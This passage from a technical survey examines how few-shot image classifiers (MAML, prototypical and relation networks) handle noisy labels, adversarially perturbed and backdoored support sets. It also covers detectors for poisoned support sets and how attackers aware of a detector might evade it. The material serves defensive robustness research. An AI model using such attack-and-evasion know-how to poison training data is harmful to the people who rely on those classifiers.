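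Chance also matters more when K is small. If annotators make each error independently, the share of wrong labels in a class varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/K). At p = 0.2, this is 0.18 for five shots and 0.09 for twenty. In the running example with five shots, this variation makes the boundary vary by about 0.54 around its average of 4.6, which is nearly as much as the average shift.

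At the same error rate, a class with five shots has a 5.8% chance of a wrong majority (three or more wrong labels). In a 5-way task, at least one class therefore has a wrong majority about 26% of the time. With 25 shots, the chance for one class is below 0.1%.

### Accuracy with one to three wrong labels per class

Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022) report the most detailed measurements in *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*. In one test, they replaced one, two or three of the five support images in every class with random images from the task's other classes. They made sure the correct class always had more images than any wrong class, so when they replaced three images, each replacement came from a different class. They call this symmetric noise.

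The table shows accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, averaged over 10,000 episodes, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.2 points. All methods except MAML use the same four-layer backbone, trained as a prototypical network and then frozen. Liang and colleagues did not test relation networks.

| Wrong labels per class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 63.3% | 53.3% | 42.6% | 31.0% |
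| Fine-tuning, linear head | 66.7% | 58.4% | 47.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning, cosine head | 67.9% | 61.9% | 51.9% | 38.4% |
| Prototypical network | 68.3% | 62.4% | 51.4% | 38.3% |
| Prototypical network without the wrong images | 68.2% | 66.1% | 62.6% | 56.9% |

When one label per class is wrong, MAML loses 10.0 points and the prototypical network loses 5.8. The two have different backbones, but the linear head loses 8.2 points with the same backbone as the prototypical network. This fits the earlier observation that a support example which conflicts with the rest keeps a large gradient during adaptation. However, the cosine head also learns by gradient descent and loses only 6.0 points, so gradient training can't be the whole explanation.

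The last row separates two causes of the lost accuracy. With two wrong labels per class, the prototypical network loses 16.9 points, about 5.7 from having only three correctly labeled images and the other 11.2 from the mislabeled ones. A perfect detector of wrong labels could recover only the 11.2 points.

In the same figures, removing one mislabeled image per class raises accuracy by 3.7 points, while removing one correctly labeled image from each class of a clean support set lowers it by 2.1. As a rough rule, then, discarding the images a detector flags raises accuracy if more than about 37% of them are mislabeled.

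Wrong labels do more harm when there are fewer shots. Mislabeling one image in three lowered the prototypical network's accuracy by 13.8 points, while using one image fewer lowered it by 5.7. With ten shots, mislabeling two images per class lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points, although the share of wrong labels was the same as for one image in five.

Liang and colleagues' 10-shot results for MAML are probably not usable. Accuracy does not change when the share of wrong labels rises from 0% to 10%, or from 30% to 40% and 50%. At 70%, accuracy is 20.0%, exactly chance. Such steps would appear if the test code had used five images per class and rounded the number of mislabeled images.

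These tests are also milder than real annotation because they fix the number of errors per class. Up to three errors per class, each additional wrong label lowers the prototypical network's accuracy more than the previous one did, so a task with unusually many errors loses more accuracy than a task with unusually few errors gains. Letting the number vary while keeping the same average error rate would probably lower average accuracy.

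### Why it matters which classes get confused

Annotators are more likely to confuse similar classes, such as wolves and huskies, than unrelated ones. Liang and colleagues imitated this with paired noise, in which all the wrong images in a class come from one other class. They drew the pairs at random for each episode so the classifier couldn't learn them in advance. In a third test, outlier noise, the wrong images came from classes outside the task, as when a web search for dogs also returns a bicycle.

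A simple model predicts which kind does the most damage. It assumes that all class centres, including those of the outliers, are a distance D apart. For a query at the centre of its class, the margin is the squared distance to the nearest wrong class's expected prototype minus the squared distance to its own. On clean data, this margin is D². The table shows how much of the margin remains when a share p of every class's supports is wrong, next to the prototypical network's measured accuracy with two wrong images out of five.

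| Source of the wrong images | Share of the margin left | At p = 0.4 | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other class in the task | 1 − 2p | 0.2 | 47.8% |
| All four other classes equally | 1 − 1.25p | 0.5 | 51.4% |
| Classes outside the task | 1 − p | 0.6 | 57.1% |

The model predicts the order correctly. When the wrong images all come from one class, they move the prototype towards a region that contains some of the task's queries. Outliers move it in a direction that usually matters less. Liang and colleagues give the same explanation and point out that paired noise amplifies the effect because the wrong images act together.

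MAML's accuracy follows the same order, at 40.7% for paired noise, 42.6% for symmetric noise and 50.0% for outliers. Reporting only "40% label noise" therefore omits the type of noise, which changes MAML's accuracy by up to about nine points.

### Medians, weighted averages and a learned aggregator

Liang and colleagues tried to make the prototype itself less sensitive to wrong labels. Their simplest replacement for the mean is the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the class's support embeddings. The mean minimises the total squared distance, which gives distant examples more influence.

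In the running example, using the median corrects for both corruptions. A's supports at 0, 1 and −10 have a median of 0, and those at 0, 1 and 22 have a median of 1. The boundary is then at 3.5 and 4 respectively, so the query at 2.5 keeps its correct label in both cases.

A second group of replacements gives each support a weight based on its similarity to the others in its class. If aᵢ is the average similarity between support i and the rest, the weights and the prototype are

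wᵢ = exp(aᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/T), c = Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ)

The temperature T sets how strongly the weights differ. A very large T gives the ordinary mean, while a very small T puts nearly all the weight on the most typical image. Liang and colleagues tried cosine similarity and two distance measures.

Their third approach, TraNFS, learns to combine the supports. It passes all 25 embeddings, each with a marker for its labelled class, through a small transformer, a network that can compare every embedding with every other. The transformer outputs the five prototypes, and the classifier then handles queries as a prototypical network does. During training, Liang and colleagues inserted wrong labels and trained the transformer to produce prototypes close to the average embedding of each class's correctly labelled images. The table compares the methods on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks.

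| How the prototype is computed | Symmetric, 1 wrong of 5 | Symmetric, 2 of 5 | Paired, 2 of 5 | Outliers, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.4% | 51.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% |
| Median | 63.2% | 51.9% | 48.8% | 57.9% |
| Cosine-weighted average | 63.5% | 52.4% | 49.4% | 58.4% |
| TraNFS, three layers | 65.1% | 56.7% | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Mean of the correct images only | 66.1% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |

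The median and the weighted average improve accuracy by at most 1.6 points in these tests. With two wrong labels under symmetric noise, the median recovers 4% of the accuracy lost to the mislabeled images, the weighted average 9%, and TraNFS 47%.

The median does much better in the running example because the corrupted image there lies far from the clean ones. A mislabelled photograph is an ordinary picture of another class, and correct images of one class also differ a lot from each other, so the wrong one may not stand out among five. TraNFS can compare an image labelled "dog" with the images labelled "cat", while the other methods compare images only within a class. This is a plausible reason for its lead, though the comparison doesn't separate this effect from other differences between the methods.

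Stronger weighting (a lower T) helps only up to a point. With squared Euclidean distance, lowering T from 25 to 5 raised accuracy from 52.1% to 53.8% on tasks with two wrong labels per class but lowered it by 0.8 points on clean tasks. At T = 1, accuracy was only 44.1% with the wrong labels and 56.8% on clean tasks.

The backbone also affects robustness. A four-layer backbone trained with negative-margin loss reached 69.7% on clean tasks but only 47.5% with two wrong labels per class. Liang and colleagues therefore kept the prototypical backbone, which was slightly less accurate on clean data but more robust.

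TraNFS, medians and similarity weights have no guarantee against an attacker. The later section on withstanding corrupted support sets covers trimmed distances, which have such a guarantee.

### All three baselines under label swaps

In *Meta-learning algorithms for Few-Shot Computer Vision*, Bennequin (2019) tested MAML, prototypical networks and relation networks on CUB and miniImageNet. Bennequin applied 0, 3, 6 or 10 label swaps to each 5-way 5-shot support set. Each swap exchanges the labels of two images from different classes, so every class keeps five images.

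A later swap can pick the same image again and may restore its label, so ten swaps don't produce twenty wrong labels. On average, 3, 6 and 10 swaps leave 22%, 37% and 52% of the 25 labels wrong, or about 5, 9 and 13 labels.

All the classifiers lost a lot of accuracy, but most still reached about 35% after ten swaps. The prototypical and relation networks lost slightly less than the others. Bennequin suggests this is because both average the features of a class's images. That fits Liang and colleagues' results for prototypical networks and MAML, but the relation network's small advantage is less certain. When Bennequin trained the same prototypical network eight times, its accuracy on identical clean CUB tasks ranged from 74.2% to 76.0%, so a difference of one or two points between methods could come from variation between training runs alone.

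Training on 10-way episodes raised accuracy but didn't make the classifiers more robust to swaps. Adding swaps to the meta-training support sets didn't help either, and it lowered accuracy on clean tasks. Liang and colleagues also found that training on noisy episodes didn't help mean or median prototypes under label swaps, but TraNFS needed it to learn to ignore wrong labels. Noisy episodes probably don't help averaging because it gives every image the same weight regardless of training.

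### Wrong labels during meta-training

Wrong labels can also occur in the meta-training data. Galjaard, Birke and colleagues (2023) studied this in *BatMan-CLR*, using a version of first-order MAML that sets the head to zero before adaptation. They replaced 0%, 30% or 60% of the meta-training labels, in both support and query sets, with random wrong ones. They tested on 2,048 clean 5-way 5-shot tasks and averaged the results over three training runs.

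| Wrong labels in meta-training | CIFAR-FS | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.5% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 65.2% | 97.7% |
| 60% | 40.3% | 90.3% |

Galjaard and colleagues report drops in accuracy as percentages of the original accuracy. The "42%" in their abstract is the fall from 69.5% to 40.3% on CIFAR-FS, or 29 percentage points.

MAML loses only 4.3 points on CIFAR-FS when 30% of the labels in meta-training are wrong. In Liang and colleagues' tests, it lost 10 points on miniImageNet when 20% of the labels in the support set were wrong. The datasets and MAML versions differ, but wrong labels would be expected to do more harm in the support set. Meta-training averages over thousands of episodes, so random errors partly cancel, whereas the classifier has only one small sample to learn from in a support set.

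To reduce the effect of wrong labels, Galjaard and colleagues train the backbone on pairs of altered copies of the same picture, which show the same class even if the label is wrong. With 60% wrong labels, this limited the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-FS to 9.4 points. The method still relies on the support labels of a new task, so it doesn't directly protect against errors in them.

### Masked and shifted images

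Yadav's September 2026 comparison covers all three baselines with images that are damaged but correctly labelled. He masked the centre of the images ("50%") or shifted them by 25%. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

| Clean / masked / shifted | CIFAR-FS | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 53.8% / 41.6% / 43.6% | 48.8% / 40.4% / 41.5% |
| Relation network | 47.6% / 39.0% / 37.5% | 38.2% / 31.1% / 31.4% |
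| MAML | 34.3% / 28.3% / 30.0% | 30.9% / 28.8% / 29.6% |

The prototypical network has the highest accuracy in every condition, but it is also the most accurate before any corruption. Masking CIFAR-FS images lowers its accuracy by 12.2 points, the relation network's by 8.6 and MAML's by 6.0. MAML's short training left its accuracy only a little above chance, so its small drop isn't a sign of robustness.

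Ranking the methods by the share of above-chance accuracy they keep gives no stable order either. On masked CIFAR-FS images, the relation network keeps 69%, the prototypical network 64% and MAML 58%. On masked miniImageNet images, MAML keeps 81%, the prototypical network 71% and the relation network 61%.

Yadav doesn't state whether he altered the supports, the queries or both. He mentions occluded and shifted query images in his introduction, which suggests that he altered the queries. If so, the results concern damaged test inputs, not corrupted support sets. If he shifted both in the same direction, the objects would still line up, and a relation network could still compare them position by position. He also doesn't say whether "50%" refers to the area of the image or to each side. If it refers to each side, the mask would hide only a quarter of the image. Yadav has published his code,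 which should settle both points.

A test of support-set robustness would keep the query examples clean and corrupt one to five support examples per class. It would also need fully trained classifiers.

### Random noise and attacks on the same network

*ANROT-HELANet* (Lee, Dam and colleagues, 2025) measures how random noise and an attack affect one few-shot classifier. The classifier represents each class by a probability distribution over embeddings instead of a single average, and compares distributions by the Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those that don't overlap. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.30. The attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single large gradient step, with ε over the same range. The table gives accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks.

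| | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, no noise in training | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Gaussian noise, with noise in training | 88.1% | 84.1% |
| FGSM, no attacks in training | 88.1% | 35.6% |
| FGSM, with attacks in training | 88.1% | 66.0% |

The first column probably reports clean accuracy rather than accuracy under noise. All four values are identical to the network's reported clean accuracy, and Lee and colleagues describe 88.1% as the accuracy without an attack. If so, the strongest random noise lowers the network's accuracy by five points without any special training, while the attack lowers it by more than fifty. Training with noise made little difference because there was little lost accuracy to recover.

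The Gaussian noise and FGSM changes may not be equally large, because Lee and colleagues add the noise to the images, while their formula applies FGSM to feature maps inside the network. In training, the noise affected both supports and queries, but they describe the test images only as "miniImageNet images", so the result can't be attributed to the support set. They also tested their own design, not any of the three baselines.

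Xu and colleagues' test on MAML is cleaner evidence because it changed only the support images and used the same bound for random noise and for the attack. The noise did almost no harm, while the attack reduced accuracy to about chance.

The size of this gap follows from the number of pixels. For a small change δ, the loss changes by about g·δ, where g is the gradient with respect to the colour values. If noise moves every value up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the change in loss is typically about ε times the Euclidean length of g. An attacker moves every value in the direction that raises the loss, so the effects add up to ε times the sum of the absolute values in g. For a miniImageNet picture with 21,168 values, this increase can be up to √21,168 (about 145) times the typical change from random noise. Even thousands of random trials are very unlikely to raise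 the loss by nearly as much as the attacker does.

The same effect occurs in a milder form with wrong labels. Two mislabeled images from one class do more harm than two from different classes, and an attacker can choose the worst combination for a given task. A classifier or detector that passes tests with random errors may therefore still fail when an attacker chooses the errors.

A model that resists adversarial attacks may not resist accidental corruption. An attack test with ε = 8/255 changes each colour value by at most about 3% of its range. A black mask changes many values by far more, and a wrong label doesn't change the image.

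## Detecting an adversarial support set before it is used

A detector checks the support set before the classifier learns from it. If it flags the set, the user can inspect the images, reject them or collect new ones. Tan and colleagues built what was, to their knowledge, the first detector for adversarially perturbed support sets. It filters some of a class's support images and measures how much this changes the classifier's output for another image of the same class. When their attacks altered all five images of a class, the detector separated poisoned from clean sets almost perfectly for relation and prototypical networks. They didn't test it on MAML.

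### Splitting and filtering one class

The detector examines one class at a time. For a class with K support images, it works as follows:

1. Pick one image at random as the auxiliary query. The other K − 1 images are the auxiliary supports.
2. Have the classifier score the auxiliary query, with the auxiliary supports representing the class. Keep the logits, which are the raw class scores before a softmax turns them into probabilities.
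3. Pass the auxiliary supports through a filter r, such as one that smooths the image, and score the same unfiltered query again.
4. Add up the absolute changes in the logits (their L1 norm).
5. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold T.

With h for the classifier's logits and q for the auxiliary query, the score is

U = ‖h(r(S_aux), q) − h(S_aux, q)‖₁

To set T, Tan and colleagues suggest computing U for clean support sets and choosing, for example, the value that U exceeds for 5% of them. This requires no examples of attacks.

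An adversarial perturbation is finely adjusted to the image, so a filter that barely affects a clean picture can undo much of the attack. The method uses such a filter to move the supports back towards the real class, while the unfiltered query stays where the attack put it. The two no longer match, and the logits change a lot.

In a prototypical network with fixed batch statistics, filtering one class's supports changes only that class's prototype, from c to c′. If z is the query's embedding, the score reduces to

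U = | ‖z − c′‖² − ‖z − c‖² |

Likewise, only one relation score changes in a relation network. If that score comes from a sigmoid, U cannot exceed 1, while squared distances have no upper limit. So each classifier needs its own threshold.

In the running example, suppose an attack moves all three of class A's supports from 0, 1 and 2 to 10, 10.5 and 11, beyond class B's prototype at 7. The network then assigns the real query at 2.5 to B. Suppose also that the filter returns altered images to their original positions but adds an error of 0.2 to every image.

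| | Clean | All three altered |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary query | 2 | 11 |
| Auxiliary supports | 0 and 1 | 10 and 10.5 |
| Squared distance from the query to their average | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| Auxiliary supports after filtering | 0.2 and 1.2 | 0.2 and 1.2 |
| Squared distance after filtering | 1.69 | 106.09 |
| Score U | 0.56 | 105.53 |

Before filtering, the altered images match each other better than the clean ones do.

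### Why accuracy among the supports isn't enough

A simpler check would omit the filter and test whether the classifier assigns the auxiliary query to the query's true class. The table shows the share of auxiliary queries that Tan and colleagues' classifiers labelled correctly. The second attack is their variant of the Carlini and Wagner attack.

| | Clean | PGD | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
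| Prototypical network, miniImageNet | 67.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Prototypical network, CUB | 84.3% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Relation network, miniImageNet | 69.7% | 73.6% | 81.5% |
| Relation network, CUB | 83.4% | 94.7% | 91.9% |
| Cross-Attention Network, miniImageNet | 78.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Cross-Attention Network, CUB | 87.6% | 99.9% | 98.7% |

The poisoned supports pass this check more often than clean ones in every row. A detector that looks for inconsistent supports would therefore flag clean sets more often than poisoned ones.

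Reversing the rule to flag sets that agree too well doesn't work either. If the five possible splits of a clean set gave independent results, a prototypical network would label all five auxiliary queries correctly for 14% of clean sets on miniImageNet and 43% on CUB. The true shares are probably higher, since in an easy class all five images tend to be easy. The rule would flag many of the best support sets. For the relation network on miniImageNet, accuracy is also too similar on clean and altered sets to tell them apart.

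In the table, the prototypical network's accuracy on clean CUB images is hard to explain. It is 84.3% with four supports per class, but Tan and colleagues list only 72.4% with five. The relation network and the Cross-Attention Network both score about one point lower with four supports than with five, as expected. The detection tests used only 25 of the 50 test classes, but every classifier was tested on the same 25, so the choice of classes doesn't obviously explain the difference.

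### The autoencoder and simpler filters

Tan and colleagues' main filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They first trained an ordinary one to reproduce clean pixels, but it detected poisoned supports poorly. Its reconstructions didn't preserve the features that the few-shot classifier uses, so filtering could also change the scores of clean sets.

They therefore continued training with a second goal. For an image x with backbone features f, and a reconstruction x̂ with features f̂, the loss averages

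0.01 · ‖x − x̂‖² / √dim(x) + ‖f − f̂‖² / √dim(f)

over the training images, where dim is the number of components. The factor of 0.01 gives the pixels little weight, so the autoencoder mainly learns to reproduce the features. Tan and colleagues call it a feature-space preserving autoencoder. They trained it on the meta-training classes without labels or adversarial images. Because the loss contains the classifier's own features, a new backbone needs a newly trained autoencoder.

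Requiring the reconstruction to reproduce the classifier's logits made detection slightly worse. For the relation network on miniImageNet, the AUROC under the second attack fell from 0.979 to 0.950.

Four simpler filters need no training. The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 window. Total variation minimisation reconstructs randomly chosen pixels so that neighbouring pixels differ less. Another filter adds random noise, and bit reduction rounds colour values to fewer levels.

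Tan and colleagues also compared their method with two general outlier detectors that don't split the support set. ODIN slightly changes an image to raise the classifier's highest class probability, divides the logits by a large constant (here 100) and flags the image if the highest probability is still low. An isolation forest repeatedly divides the data at random and flags points that end up alone after few divisions.

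### Detection scores by classifier and filter

The table shows the AUROC that Tan and colleagues measured on miniImageNet, in the form PGD / second attack. Both attacks were at full strength and altered all five support images.

| Filter | Relation network | Prototypical network | Cross-Attention Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.999 / 0.979 | 0.999 / 0.973 | 0.999 / 0.999 |
| Median filter | 0.998 / 0.936 | 0.998 / 0.945 | 0.995 / 0.963 |
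| Total variation minimisation | 0.813 / 0.520 | 0.999 / 0.960 | 0.938 / 0.983 |
| Random noise | 0.765 / 0.455 | 0.998 / 0.902 | 0.657 / 0.007 |
| Bit reduction | 0.415 / 0.297 | 0.357 / 0.422 | 0.938 / 0.999 |

Under PGD, the autoencoder gives a poisoned support set a higher score than a clean one in about 999 of 1,000 random pairs, which is an AUROC of about 0.999. On CUB, its AUROC is between 0.997 and 0.999 under PGD, but drops to 0.942 for the prototypical network under the second attack. The median filter does almost as well under PGD and is much easier to set up, so any new detector should have to beat it.

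For the prototypical network under PGD, random noise works nearly as well as the autoencoder as a filter, but for the relation network the choice of filter matters a lot. Tan and colleagues gave the two methods different backbones and image sizes, so this difference may have little to do with how the methods compare images.

Bit reduction probably fails because it is too weak. Tan and colleagues reduced colours to six bits, which leaves 64 levels about 4 units apart on the 0 to 255 scale. Their strongest PGD attack shifts values by up to 12 units, or three levels, so most of the perturbation remains after rounding.

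An AUROC far below 0.5 means clean sets score higher than poisoned ones. Reversing the alarm condition would turn the 0.007 for random noise into 0.993, but the user would have to know in advance which classifier and attack require the reversal. On CUB under PGD, bit reduction has an AUROC of 0.939 for the Cross-Attention Network and 0.057 for the prototypical network, so the same alarm condition would not work for both.

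For weaker versions of both attacks, Tan and colleagues show the scores only in charts. They report that the autoencoder did well in all settings and always beat the median filter for the relation network and the Cross-Attention Network. The two outlier detectors did well in some settings and failed in others. The isolation forest failed even though Tan and colleagues used some of the attack data to choose its number of trees, which gave it an advantage.

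The coarse step size of these PGD attacks, described in the section on adversarially perturbed support images, may also have made them easier to filter out.

### Why logits work better than labels

Tan and colleagues also tried a score based on predicted labels. To compute it, they use each of the five images in turn as the auxiliary query, filter the other four and count how often the classifier assigns the query to the wrong class. The table compares the two scores for the autoencoder, again listing AUROC under PGD and then under the second attack.

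| | Change in logits | Wrong labels after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Relation network, miniImageNet | 0.999 / 0.979 | 0.451 / 0.723 |
| Relation network, CUB | 0.997 / 0.974 | 0.326 / 0.524 |
| Prototypical network, miniImageNet | 0.999 / 0.973 | 0.903 / 0.558 |
| Prototypical network, CUB | 0.999 / 0.942 | 0.997 / 0.782 |

For the relation network on miniImageNet under PGD, the score falls from near-perfect to slightly below chance. Using only labels loses information because the logits can change a lot before the label does. If the filter in the running example moved the altered auxiliary supports only to 8 and 8.5, the squared distance from the query would rise from 0.56 to 7.56. That is still less than the squared distance of 16 to class B, so the label would stay the same. The score would change by 7, about 12 times the change for the clean set.

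The label-based score also counts errors unrelated to an attack. The network misclassifies clean supports fairly often when it uses them to classify each other, and if the filter is too weak to disrupt an altered set, that set produces fewer errors than a clean one. With the median filter, the prototypical network's AUROC is 0.000 under PGD on both datasets, which means the score almost always ranked clean sets as more suspicious than altered ones.

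Tan and colleagues conclude that logits are more informative than labels. This holds for the autoencoder and the median filter, but not for total variation minimisation with the relation network, where labels gave a higher AUROC than logits in all four tests (for example, 0.891 against 0.813 under PGD on miniImageNet).

### When the attacker alters fewer images

The detector did worse when Tan and colleagues altered only one of the five support images. They tested this only on the Cross-Attention Network, presented the results in a chart, and described detection as still reasonable. They point out that the altered image may be the auxiliary query, which is not filtered. With one random split, this happens in a fifth of cases.

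A simplified prototypical network shows that the other cases are harder too. Suppose that all clean images of a class have the same embedding, the attack moves each altered image's embedding by the same vector of length D, and the filter fully reverses this shift without affecting clean images. If all five images are altered, the auxiliary query and auxiliary prototype start at the same point and end up a distance D apart, so U = D². If only one of the four auxiliary supports is altered, the auxiliary prototype starts at distance D/4 from the clean query and ends up at the same point, so U = D²/16. The table averages U over all five splits.

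| Altered images out of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average U, as a share of D² | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Shift of the class prototype, as a share of D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Altering one image instead of five reduces the prototype's shift to a fifth but the detector's score to a twentieth. An attacker who needs only a moderate shift is therefore harder to detect than the smaller share of altered images suggests. Averaging over all splits, an option Tan and colleagues recommend, at least avoids the cases where the only altered image is the query. This takes little computation for prototypical and relation networks, because the detector has to filter and embed each image only once.

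Tan and colleagues expect results for two to four altered images to lie between those for one and five. The simplified model predicts the same, but nobody has measured it. They also argue that attacks on one image do less damage, which is true of their own attack, but Xu and colleagues did considerable damage to MAML with one well-chosen image. If Oldewage and colleagues' joint attack altered a fifth of each class in a 5-shot task, the detector would have only one altered image per class to find.

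### From AUROC to false alarms

A user needs to know how many poisoned sets the detector catches at a given rate of false alarms. The AUROC doesn't give this directly, but it does set a lower limit. With an AUROC of A and a false alarm rate of x, the detection rate is at least

1 − (1 − A)/x

because a lower detection rate would remove more area under the curve than is missing. At 5% false alarms, an AUROC of 0.999 guarantees that the detector catches at least 98% of poisoned sets. The prototypical network's 0.973 under the second attack guarantees only 46%, and its 0.942 on CUB guarantees nothing. The actual rates may be much higher.

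When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches most attacks. Suppose 1% of class sets are poisoned, and the detector flags 95% of the poisoned sets and 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 class sets, it would flag 95 of the 100 poisoned sets and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, would be correct.

A 5-way task also requires five checks. If their results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a completely clean task is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. In a 20-way task it would be 64%. The next table shows the effect of a stricter threshold, assuming the detector still catches 95% of poisoned sets. The last column shows how much of that detection rate an AUROC of 0.999 would guarantee.

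| False alarms per clean class | Share of alarms that are true | Clean 5-way tasks with an alarm | Guaranteed detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 23% | 98% |
| 1% | 49% | 4.9% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.5% | None |

A study of a detector should therefore report the detection rate at false alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, along with the AUROC. Measuring at the 0.1% rate takes many clean sets, because 1,000 of them would produce only about one false alarm. The 1% share of poisoned sets is an assumption. A user with reason to expect that a fifth of the sets are poisoned can expect 83% of alarms to be true, even at a false alarm rate of 5%.

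False alarms are harmful in few-shot learning because rejecting a class may mean losing the only five pictures of a rare disease. The detector also doesn't identify which of the five images are altered, so the user can't discard only those.

The threshold has to come from other classes, because the new class has no spare clean images. Tan and colleagues tested new classes from the same dataset as the training classes. If a user trains the autoencoder on everyday photographs and then applies the detector to medical scans, the autoencoder may reproduce the features of clean scans less well. Clean sets would then have higher scores, and the false alarm rate would exceed the planned 5%.

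### One shot, wrong labels and backdoors

With one support image per class, step 1 uses the only image and leaves no auxiliary supports, so the score is undefined. One substitute is the distance the filter moves a support's embedding, ‖f(r(x)) − f(x)‖, which needs no split and so works with any number of shots. Tan and colleagues don't report results for this baseline, but comparing against it would show whether the split improves detection.

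They didn't test wrong labels, and the design isn't suited to them because a mislabelled photograph contains no fine pattern for the filter to remove. If A's third support in the running example were really a picture of B at 7, the largest U in any split would be 2.6, compared with more than 100 under the attack. The simple accuracy check without a filter would do better, because with 0 and 1 as auxiliary supports, the classifier would assign the image at 7 to B.

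Wrong labels make a class's supports agree with each other less than usual, while Tan and colleagues' attack makes them agree more. A detector that covers both needs at least two scores, and the second score adds false alarms.

The detector hasn't been tested on backdoors either. The hidden perturbations in the few-shot backdoor attack described earlier are small and finely adjusted, so a filter might disturb them, but they move the features of clean images less than an attack that makes a class fail does. In the running example with a second number for the trigger, the attack shifts that number by only 2 for A's supports. If the filter undid the shift, U would be 3.4, which is six times the clean value but only a thirtieth of the score for the attack that moves all of A's supports past B. The defence in *Adapting Few-Shot Classification via In-Process Defense* protects feature extraction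 but doesn't tell the user whether a support set is poisoned.

### What covering MAML would require

Prototypical and relation networks can score a new split of the support set from stored embeddings, but MAML has to rerun its inner loop because the auxiliary supports determine the adapted weights. Applied directly to MAML, the method would take one image from each class as an auxiliary query, leaving 20 auxiliary supports in a 5-way 5-shot task. MAML would adapt once to the unfiltered supports and then five more times, with a different class filtered each time.

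The check requires six adaptations per split, or 30 for all five splits. Raghu and colleagues measured 0.37 seconds per task on an older graphics card, which puts the full check at about 11 seconds. With ANIL, which adapts only the head, it takes just over 2 seconds. These times are acceptable for a support set that a user submits once, but slow for a study with thousands of test episodes.

Filtering one class at a time is necessary to identify the altered class. But in MAML, filtering pictures of cats can also change the logits for dogs, and the class that fails may not be the altered one. After each adaptation, the detector should score the auxiliary queries of all five classes, not just the filtered one. The extra scoring adds little computation because it needs only forward passes.

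Batch normalisation can distort the measurement. The original MAML code normalises all queries in a batch together, so an auxiliary query submitted alone would have unreliable logits even on clean data. Normalising with the support set's statistics avoids this, but filtering one class then slightly changes the normalisation of every other class.

The autoencoder needs a set of features to preserve, but MAML's backbone can change with each task. The starting network's features are the natural choice because Raghu and colleagues found that adaptation hardly changes the backbone on clean miniImageNet tasks. If this also holds for poisoned sets, measuring how far the filter moves each support's embedding in the starting network could replace all 30 adaptations. A test on MAML should include both the embedding measurement and the version with 30 adaptations. It should also check whether altered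 supports agree with each other as strongly in MAML as in the prototypical network, because the method depends on this agreement and no one has reported it for MAML.

### Attackers who know of the detector

Tan and colleagues call their detector attack-agnostic because it doesn't train on any attack. They designed their attacks only to make the classifier fail, not to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for support sets that make the classifier fail and also score below the detection threshold. Tan and colleagues' results don't show how hard finding such support sets is.

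Defences for ordinary classifiers can look stronger than they are. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019) note in *MetaAdvDet* that new attacks defeated seven of nine defences whose apparent strength came from hiding useful gradients. A fair test would give the attacker the filter, the threshold and the splitting procedure, then measure how much accuracy the classifier loses on the sets that pass the filter. *FCert* (2024), which proposes a classifier with a proven guarantee, already assumes an attacker who knows the clean supports, the algorithm with all its settings and the underlying model's parameters.

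A detector that fails this test can still be useful against attackers who don't know about it or can't access the model. Tan and colleagues left attacks made without access to the model for future work.

### Later detectors

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published AUROC results for a newer detector on adversarially perturbed support sets with any of the three baselines. Recent work focuses on accidental errors and usually combines detection with repair.

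Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-guided Diffusion for Noise Few-Shot Learning*, start from the observation that the features of clean images from one class vary mainly in a few directions. Their method, CRDProto, estimates these directions for each class and collects them in a matrix U_k. For a support with features fᵢ, it then measures how much lies outside them:

eᵢ = ‖fᵢ − U_k U_kᵀ fᵢ‖²

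CRDProto also measures the cosine similarity between fᵢ and a vector that represents the meaning of the class. It flags a support that fails both checks, then gradually moves the flagged features back towards the class's main directions so the classifier can still use the example.

With a CLIP backbone, CRDProto's accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks falls from 90.6% with no label swaps to 80.0% when 40% of the supports have swapped labels and 63.8% when 60% do. A second test replaces supports with outliers. The two tests should be identical at 0% noise, but Wu and colleagues report 87.9% for the second. The gap is exactly 2.75 points, and it is the same on tieredImageNet and at 40% noise on both datasets. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce identical gaps, so the numbers need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

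CRDProto would probably miss Tan and colleagues' attack. If all five supports of a class move to the same place, CRDProto estimates the main directions from the altered images, so eᵢ stays small. The comparison with the class's meaning might reveal the attack, but CRDProto flags a support only if it fails both checks.

*DDSF* (Ye, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that finds anomalous supports with a determinantal point process, a probability model that gives higher probability to sets of dissimilar items, and then repairs their features. The table gives the method's accuracy.

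| | DDSF | Without DDSF |
|---|---|---|
| 1-shot, clean | 71.9% | 58.0% |
| 1-shot, 30% noise | 60.6% | 46.8% |
| 5-shot, clean | 88.1% | 80.2% |
| 5-shot, 30% noise | 79.9% | 71.0% |

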